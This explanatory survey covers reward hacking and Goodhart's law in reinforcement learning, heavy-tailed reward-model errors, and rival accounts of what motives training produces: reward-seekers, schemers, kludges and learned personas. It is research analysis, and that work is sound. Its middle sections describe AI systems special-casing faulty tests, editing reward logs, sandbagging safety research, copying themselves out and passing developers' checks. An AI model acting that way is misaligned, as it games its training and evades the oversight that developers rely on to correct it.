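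Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it, with no option in between.

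This changes once the robot can act at random. Let one policy clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, and let another clean the attic with probability 0.5 and always clean the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5, while their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.)

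A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Each reward therefore has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of these frequencies. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change will improve one and worsen the other. If they are exact opposites, every improvement in one worsens the other. Such conflicts exist even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, so excluding bad policies doesn't remove them.

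For a finite list of policies, there are safe proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original statement of the result.

The definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they disagree even slightly, or if some policy has a low proxy score and a high true value, even when optimisation is unlikely to find that policy. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change on the way. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would specify which proxies are reasonable to begin with and how low the true reward must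 fall to count as hacking.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why a proxy often works well at first. In a finite environment, the possible action frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves a policy through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, both rise. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

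Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east. Each step east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. Then the policy meets a wall running south-east, so each step now goes 0.6 east and 0.8 south. The proxy still gains 0.6 per step, but the true reward loses about 0.39. The policy may meet more walls and change direction at each one. Each time, the proxy's gain per step shrinks, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

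Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They ran experiments in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made a series of proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 cases. The effect was therefore common in these environments, but the figure depends on how the rewards were chosen, and it may not apply to proxies that people design deliberately or to larger environments.

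The same account leads to a rule for stopping early. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the steepest gain is 1 and θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.87. The gain along the wall is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the wall. If we knew θ was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and training could continue, because every true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would still be rising.

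The rule stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards would fall. It prevented every such fall in the experiments, but stopping this early also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the developers think.

### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation differently, with the penalty β · D for drifting from the starting model. They hope that the reward model is accurate enough near that model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

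An answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The errors are light-tailed if large ones become rare at least exponentially fast, as on a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Suppose the starting model's errors average zero and either follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (the light-tailed case) or exceed any large number t with probability 1/t³ (the heavy-tailed case).

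Now suppose that a new policy behaves like the old one, except that it gives answers with an error above t with probability 1/t. This raises the average score by at least about 1 point, because the policy gains more than t points a fraction 1/t of the time. The drift D this requires is approximately:

| Error above | New probability | Drift, heavy-tailed | Drift, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 5 |
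| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 500 |

With heavy tails, the policy can gain its extra point with almost no drift. It can gain 10 points with a drift of 0.02 by producing errors above 10,000 in one of every thousand answers. The other 999 answers are no better than before. No fixed β makes this strategy unattractive. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as we like and a drift as close to zero as we like.

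With light tails, this trick requires more drift as t grows. Raising the average error by 1 point takes a drift of at least 0.5, achieved by shifting the whole bell curve by 1, and raising it by 10 points takes at least 50. A limit on drift therefore also limits how much error the policy can exploit. If V follows the same bell curve as X and is independent of it, the best policy under the penalty raises the average of each by 1/β. With β at 0.5, the score rises by 4, of which 2 is true value. With β at 0.1, the true value rises by 10. Half of the improvement in the score is still error, but optimising harder increases the true value, so this is only the regressional effect.

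This result requires errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true values follow the bell curve, but only mediocre answers, those with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all the extremely high scores then go to mediocre answers, and the average true value of the top scorers tends to zero as the cutoff for a top score rises. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

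In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of two open reward models are heavy-tailed, mostly by looking at how the models scored thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 while causing a drift of about 13, so this method failed to produce a large gain with little drift. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000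 possible texts, and future rewards may behave differently. A stock-trading agent's profits, for example, are naturally heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the problem in the table, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that these policies exist. Training may produce others that score just as well by giving better answers.

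### Does the mathematics apply to real agents?

Many proxies can be optimised moderately without damaging the true goal. The true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the cases that Karwowski's team tried. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, though that was before reasoning models began to exploit flaws in their tests. They also cite an experiment in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

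An agent might also allow for Goodhart's law if it knows that its objective is only a proxy. Suppose a default policy scores 0 on the proxy, a moderate one 5 and an extreme one 10. The first two scores are accurate, but the extreme policy's true value is equally likely to be 20 points higher or 20 points lower than its score. These errors cancel out on average, so an agent that maximises expected value picks the extreme policy. If the agent then learns that maximising the proxy is worse than following the default policy, it can rule out the favourable error. The extreme policy's expected value falls to −10, so the agent picks the moderate one.

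The agent has used only the knowledge that Goodhart's law applies. However, this correction can easily fail. If a slightly different extreme policy scores 9.9, and the agent treats the errors in the two policies' scores as unrelated, it will switch to that policy. To do better, it needs to know something about how the errors are related, and therefore about what people actually want.

A more basic objection is that these results apply to something that searches for the highest score, which a trained agent may not do. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect its plan to produce. This agent doesn't care about diamonds themselves and has a reason to look for plans the person would overrate, so its designers would need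 a grader with no exploitable errors. Turner considers such a grader extremely hard to build and also unnecessary, because training could produce an agent that values diamonds directly. That agent would have no reason to look for overrated plans, and its values could be imperfect without it trying to exploit every flaw in them.

This is a good reason not to treat every imperfect goal as a score that an agent will maximise, but it doesn't show that imperfect values are safe. An agent that achieves difficult things must be very selective about its plans, however it works internally. If it values something slightly different from diamonds, it may still compete with people for the resources to make that instead.

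Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, defend a much wider use of Goodhart's law. They agree that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the network cannot represent the perfect solution, the data are finite, and the search stops before finding the best parameters. But they draw the opposite conclusion from Turner's. Because finite data specify the objective on only some of the possible inputs, they treat misgeneralisation as a second source of misspecification, to which the same mathematics applies. A discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open, so they consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write the true goal down, so nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want to limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early with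 a margin of safety.

The last step is a convincing argument for caution, because developers can't tell from the success of moderate optimisation so far how much further they can go. The claim about the default is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results on tails hold for particular families of distributions, and not knowing the tail of a discrepancy is no evidence that it is heavy. The training failures they list also count against the claim as well as for it, because a model that falls short of its objective doesn't perfectly maximise the proxy either.

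### Goals that nobody wrote down

Gradient descent raises the training reward, whatever goal the agent has learned. If the reward is correct, more training does not in itself exploit the gap between the learned goal and the intended one, and it may close the gap if it includes situations where the two goals call for different actions. But the agent's own search for actions that serve its goal can exploit the gap. An assistant that books restaurants out of habit will make a useless booking during a pandemic, while one that searched for ways to get as many bookings as possible might book a table for Alice every evening of the year.

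The theorem of Skalse's team still applies if we can describe the learned goal as a reward function in a finite environment. Unless that goal is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the intended goal does, some changes in policy that serve one goal will harm the other. We can't tell from the theorem how large the harm is or whether the agent will find those changes. The early-stopping rule is little help, because developers would need an upper bound on the angle between the intended goal and the learned one, which they can't read from the network. If the agent's goal shifts from one situation to another, as the definition of Shah's team allows, the agent may have no single score to maximise.

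Claims about catastrophe would need a richer model. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model must contain to test the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Among other things, the agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be built into the model as basic elements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does build in the things people value, so its proof of unlimited loss can't settle whether a real agent with a slightly wrong goal would cause a catastrophe. That depends partly on how hard the agent searches, and so on what kind of motives training gives it.

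## Rival predictions about the motives training produces

An agent can score well in training because it wants what its designers want, because it wants reward, or because it wants something else and has worked out that scoring well will help it get that. To predict what it will do after training, we need some idea of which motives training tends to produce. Some researchers reason from what training selects for, while others look at how each step of training changes a network or at the human text that language models learn from first. These approaches have led to different conclusions.

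### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its behaviour. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish in the middle of its view. If grabbing rubbish leads to high reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the grab, so the pattern gains influence.

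A pattern's influence is roughly the difference it would make to delete it:

D(π without the pattern ‖ π)

D is the same measure of difference between policies used in the penalty for drifting from a starting model. If deleting the pattern hardly changes the robot's action probabilities in any situation, the pattern has little influence. The formula is only illustrative, because it is unclear what deleting a pattern from a real network would mean.

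A motive is a pattern that makes an action more likely when the AI expects that action to lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as broad as world peace or as narrow as a closing bracket after every opening one. Like the definitions of goal misgeneralisation, this definition describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for wanting things.

Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The main causes and effects run as follows:

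actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

To see how well a motive does, we find what it aims at on this chain and ask whether an agent pursuing that aim would increase the motive's influence. An agent that wants reward clearly would. So would an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, if it realises that it must get through training before it can make them.

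A motive can also do well because what the agent wants shares a cause with influence. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If its best way to get a high number is to pass tests, passing them also raises its reward. But if it learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without earning more reward, and training stops strengthening the motive. How well this motive does therefore depends on what the agent can do.

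### Why a flawed reward counts against the intended motive

Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of which is wrong, and a reward model adds up to 5 points. An agent that wants to write what the user asked for passes nine tests and explains that the tenth is faulty. The reward model gives this explanation 3 points, for a total of 12. An agent that wants reward writes a special case to pass the tenth test, adds a confident summary that earns all 5 points, and gets 15. If the tests and the reward model had been right, both agents could have scored 15, so correcting the reward removes the advantage of the wrong motive but does not favour the right one.

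Training could still produce the intended motive despite its lower score, because the starting network already leans towards some motives. In the model, this initial leaning is a prior, which selection updates much as evidence updates a belief. Suppose the intended motive begins with 1,000 times the influence of reward-seeking, and each round of training shifts the ratio by 1 per cent towards reward-seeking. The two would have equal influence after about 700 rounds.

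But training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If the agent never tries writing a special case for a faulty test, the extra 3 points make no difference. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. An agent that developers catch and penalise early for a crude trick may never try a subtler one. If chance events like these matter a great deal, a single causal graph will predict the outcome poorly.

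Training on faulty tests might also change the agent's beliefs instead of its motives. It could still want to help but come to believe that developers like hard-coded answers. Telling it that they don't would fix the problem, whereas a reward-seeker would keep hard-coding answers as long as doing so earned reward.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

The coding agent would earn close to the maximum reward with any of several kinds of motive. Mallen and Shlegeris group these motives into three families according to where the thing the agent wants lies on the causal chain.

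Fitness-seekers aim at having influence on the AI's behaviour, or at a close cause of it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that others are about as plausible. Many learning algorithms strengthen an action at time t in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where γ makes later rewards count for less. An agent could care about the return on its current action and be indifferent to how its later actions fare. If a single reward comes at the end of a task, as is usual for language models, this agent behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the whole task. It may be less dangerous, though, because one action is rarely enough to seize control of anything, and its separate actions might not cooperate.

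An influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after training, and will give up reward for that. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give the agent real control over its own training inside an isolated computer, and tell it the truth about its situation. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers will then refuse to release it, while an influence-seeker should behave as the developers want. But a reward-seeker may not believe the offer, particularly if developers have trained it on earlier tests of this kind.

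Schemers want something that having influence would let them bring about, such as paperclips in the distant future, and they perform well in training to gain that influence. Almost any long-term goal can lead to this behaviour. Schemers may not score quite as well as fitness-seekers, because they have reasons to do things that risk their influence, such as copying themselves to outside computers or deliberately doing safety research badly. They may also mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity, in which case training can remove the motive.

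Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together earn high reward. A coding agent might like passing tests, pleasing the reward model and finishing quickly, with each motive active only in certain situations. Such an agent doesn't need to know anything about its training.

| Motive | Faulty test in training | Honest test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motive | Reports the fault | Declines the reward | Does the task |
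| Reward-seeker | Passes the test by a trick | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if still in training |
| Influence-seeker | Passes the test by a trick | Declines the reward | Protects its position |
| Schemer | Passes the test by a trick | Declines the reward | Seeks long-term power |
| Kludge | Passes the test by a trick | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts |

The classic story about proxy goals describes the simplest kind of kludge, one with a single proxy goal. The mouse that learned to run to the corner had picked up something that went along with reward in training, and it had no interest in reward itself. A proxy goal can also turn an agent into a schemer if the goal concerns the distant future and the agent comes to understand how its training works. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats this as one of the main routes to scheming. Before the agent understands its training,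 though, it gets less reward whenever it pursues such a goal by giving up points now for later gains, so training tends to weaken the goal.

All three families earn about the same reward, so other considerations have to decide between them. One general motive can guide behaviour in every task, whereas a kludge needs a new piece for each kind of reward. When a model with kludged motives can predict what would score well on an unfamiliar task but has no motive to do it, training pushes the model towards a more general motive. Language models similarly learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough. Acting on narrow habits is also faster than reasoning from a distant goal.

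There is also an argument that schemers should turn into fitness-seekers. A schemer has to keep track of wanting reward only as a means to something else. If this extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, nothing maintains it, and it may disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants reward or influence.

Predictions must also account for developers, who test their models and change the training when they dislike the results. This makes reward-seekers and many kludges less likely, because tests should expose them at some point. It makes the intended motive more likely, but also influence-seekers and competent schemers, which would try to pass the tests. Redwood Research therefore worries less about misalignment that nobody notices than about developers who notice it, train until the signs disappear, and release the resulting model.

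In a 2026 clarification, Mallen stressed that the same behaviour in training can have very different consequences later. A model that cheats on tests because it wants reward might find new ways to get reward as it becomes more capable, whereas one that cheats out of a narrow habit probably won't try anything new. We therefore can't tell how worried to be from the cheating alone.

Mallen also accepted Oliver Habryka's objection that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. Such reflection might matter more than anything in the causal graph. An agent that wants reward on the current task has little reason to make its future self want the same thing, while an agent with even a weak long-term goal has more reason to. Wanting reward also makes less sense in situations where none is given. Ideas that spread between copies of an AI through shared memory might also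 shape its motives, much as culture has shaped human motives alongside natural selection. If so, the motives that matter could form after training has finished, and a model of what training selects would miss them.

### Does training produce agents that want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner had already argued against expecting training to produce reward-seekers. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For a person, the equivalent would be preferring the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to a pizza that gave no pleasure.

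When somebody eats pizza with friends, the reward in their brain strengthens the thoughts that led them to do it. Those thoughts may have been "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends", and none of them need have been about reward. Turner makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish, so the button strengthens rubbish-collecting. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no existing desire to press it. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button would make it care about buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

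Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these theorems fail in the real world, where an agent can't try every action. If they held, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict, however far away the drugs were.

He also considers the argument that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that want reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like the red doors in the training mazes, and that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

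This is a good argument against assuming that an agent must want whatever its training maximises, and it makes proxies more plausible. But it relies on reward and the intended goal always coinciding. When a test is faulty they don't, and an agent that wants only correct code loses points. An agent with a kludge of motives can still match the reward-seeker by learning a special trick for faulty tests, which reopens the question of whether training favours more general motives. Turner allowed in 2022 that if an agent trains on everything from mazes to sonnets, thoughts about reward may get strengthened on every task, while thoughts about mazes get strengthened only in mazes.

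The original argument is weaker still for language models. The robot had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner added that he hadn't appreciated this when he wrote the essay, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. He now regards this as an empirical question.

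### Characters learned from human text

A different prediction starts from pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict what people will write. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit earlier writers with the idea.

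On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what kind of character would give that answer. In its strictest form, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being honest and 1 per cent to it being malicious. An honest programmer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. This would explain why models trained on insecure code also talked of harming people.

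If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would supply it, so the example would be no evidence of malice. Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting, where they change the request in training so that bad behaviour counts as doing what the user asked. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They consider the strict Bayesian version of this account somewhat too strong, but think it captures much of what happens.

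Some later findings fit the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers could still use directions that formed early in pretraining to increase or reduce the same traits after later training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on stories about human characters could transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. In a shorter statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

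If this is right, a misaligned assistant will probably have human faults, such as ambition or resentment, or faults borrowed from fictional AIs, rather than an arbitrary goal that happened to fit the reward. The intended motive is also more likely than it would be on a simple count of goals, because pretraining includes many examples of helpful, honest people. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the assistant may be assembled from fragments of many speakers and so value things its developers never intended. Such an assistant looks a lot like a kludge whose pieces come from human text.

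The account may also be incomplete. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of them cares about engagement. The system as a whole would be pursuing a proxy that we couldn't find by studying the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe this possibility and several others, ranging from a model with no aims of its own to one that plays the Assistant for alien reasons.

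Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, and let the model complete the user's sentence. In one case it chose the side of the coin that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent of the time. Its pretrained model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was meant to be the user's. The researchers don't think observations like this settle much either way.

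Pretraining may also matter less as a language model receives more reinforcement learning, which would make the account less accurate. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character from human text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when the amount of reinforcement learning grew a great deal, but they think it could. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a problem that would remain even if the account stayed accurate. Pretraining data contain no examples of a real superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave, and it might not extrapolate as people would wish.

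### Failures without a consistent goal

All these predictions assume that a failing AI will be pursuing a goal. It might instead fail in a different way each time. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its reasoning that the equation was true, answered that it was false, and then corrected itself. It is hard to name a goal that this behaviour serves. An agent that fails this inconsistently could still cause serious accidents, but it would be unlikely to carry out a long plan against its developers.

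A kludge of motives can look incoherent from outside because different motives take over in different situations, so a few inconsistent failures don't rule out proxies. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that trend continues, the failures of more capable systems may be more coherent.

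### Counting possible goals

Some researchers expect schemers because so many goals would lead to scheming. Carlsmith sets out this counting argument with a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, the model must value gold coins, reward, or something closely correlated with them. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as it sees that collecting coins now will help it later. More goals therefore lead to high scores through scheming than without it, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we know of a reason it wouldn't.

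This assumes that training is about equally likely to land on any of the networks that score well. If it isn't, we need to weight them:

P(schemer) = N_s·w_s / (N_s·w_s + N_o·w_o)

The probability that training produces a schemer is N_s w_s / (N_s w_s + N_o w_o), where N_s and N_o are the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that score well, and w_s and w_o are the average weights that training gives to each kind. Suppose there are 1,024 schemers for each non-schemer. With equal weights, the probability of a schemer is 99.9 per cent. If each schemer takes 10 more bits to specify than a non-schemer, and each extra bit halves its weight, the probability drops to 50 per cent. With 15 extra bits, it is about 3 per cent. We can therefore infer very little from the number of schemers until we know the weights.

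Carlsmith recognises this problem. If we know only that Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that he went to a Chinese restaurant, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training also selects strongly among goals. Even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, 100 steps that each halved that ratio would make the numbers equal, and a large training run has far more steps than that. He therefore relies on a looser version of the argument, which he admits is unprincipled, that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

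Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, although almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere. Other researchers showed that networks can also learn such bad solutions. They deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these solutions, although many lay close to the ones it found.

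Any count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we randomly choose the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. Counting goals, networks or kinds of motive can likewise give different answers. The post still gives counting arguments some weight if they closely reflect how training works.

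Defenders of the counting argument replied to Belrose and Pope that the count should be of a network's parameter settings. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It might still favour schemers if their goals can be very simple. But a schemer also needs the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training, and Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of needing this reasoning outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

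The comparison with addition is also limited, because a schemer would pass a similar test. Testing a network on new sums shows that it learned to add, since a network that had learned something else would get them wrong. But a schemer has every reason to behave well on new examples that resemble training. Good generalisation to such examples is therefore evidence against wildly erratic networks, but much weaker evidence against a schemer or a network that learned a proxy and has not yet faced a situation where the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behaviour.

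Belrose and Pope also object that goals may not be the right thing to count, because they regard a goal as a convenient description of behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the question need not have an exact answer. They say evolution and gradient descent face the easier problem of producing the right behaviour in every situation a system is likely to meet. In their view, a system that does this is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

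That is persuasive for a frog in a pond full of flies, but less so for an AI whose circumstances change after training, because Theorem 1 concerns exactly the situations that training made unlikely. We can still ask what the frog will do when somebody scatters black pellets around it, without asking what it really wants.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network that searches internally for high-scoring plans would end up scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, it would pick something like cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating, rather than blackmailing the hospital. This is a reasonable argument against expecting such a system to scheme, but the system still fails because it optimises a proxy until the proxy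 stops being useful.

### What researchers expect

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. His figure is for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He thinks shorter tasks and more adversarial training early on could lower the probability. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1 per cent or less for scheming that arises spontaneously in future AI systems. Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixtures. It also thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, partly because inoculation prompting may let well-meaning models earn nearly as much reward as fitness-seekers would.

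In 2022, Google DeepMind's safety researchers divided the causes of misalignment into specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and they kept this division in a 2025 update. The division doesn't measure how common each cause is.

These opinions are weak evidence about what training will produce. The two numerical estimates differ by a factor of at least 250 and concern somewhat different systems. Neither covers proxy goals in general, since an agent can pursue a proxy without scheming. People who make such estimates also read one another's work, and Carlsmith acknowledges that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

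## Evolved proxies in environments evolution never tested

Researchers estimate what training will produce mostly by argument, but animals are agents that a selection process has already produced. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly and through relatives. In the last few centuries, people have changed the surroundings of many species by building roads, clearing forests and lighting beaches. We can therefore observe how animals behave in situations that played no part in their evolution.

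### Why animals have drives instead of a wish for fitness

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In their view, an animal's behaviour comes from adaptations, mechanisms that spread because they helped its ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and not from working out how best to pass on its genes. Selection acts on these mechanisms over many generations, so it can't adjust what one individual does in the situation it faces now. Only the mechanisms can do that, and they respond in the way that used to work.

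Their example is a woman called Susan who puts salt on her eggs. The useful questions are what makes people like salt, and how that liking matched the body's need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. It would be a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. People still like salt today, when it is cheap and plentiful.

Some evolved mechanisms do pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect these to be immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They think it is probably impossible for any computational system to have a goal like "maximise your fitness". That is a strong claim, but there is a simpler reason to expect proxies. The ecologists Robertson and Hutto (2006) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* that an animal often has to choose before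 it can know the consequences. A bird choosing where to nest in spring can't see how many of its chicks will survive the summer, but it can see how dense the shrubs are. If dense shrubs have usually meant more surviving chicks, selection will favour birds that look for them.

Selection also cannot adapt organisms to conditions in advance. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes the environment that shaped an adaptation as a statistical composite of past conditions, each weighted by how often it occurred and how much it affected reproduction. A condition that no ancestor met has no weight, much as a level that never appears in training has no effect on the trained policy.

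### When a proxy beats the real goal

A bird that cares about shrubs instead of descendants may look like a second-best design. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated agents to show that it can be the best one available. They let a search choose the agent's reward function, as evolution chooses what an animal finds rewarding. For each candidate reward r, an agent spends its whole life learning from r, and a separate fitness function F then scores its life history h. The best reward is

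r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that earns reward, while an outer search looks for the reward function whose learners reach the highest average fitness. One candidate simply rewards fitness, so the best reward function can't do worse than that. The open questions were how much better it would do and what it would reward.

In one experiment, the agent is a bird in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats. It learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, but the model uses only the bird's current observation, so the plans ignore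 which corridors it has already checked.

The search covered rewards of the form

reward = a · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards novelty. It is 0 for something the bird did one step ago and 0.9 for something it last did ten steps ago. The results are averages over 200 simulated environments:

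| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself (eating only) | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

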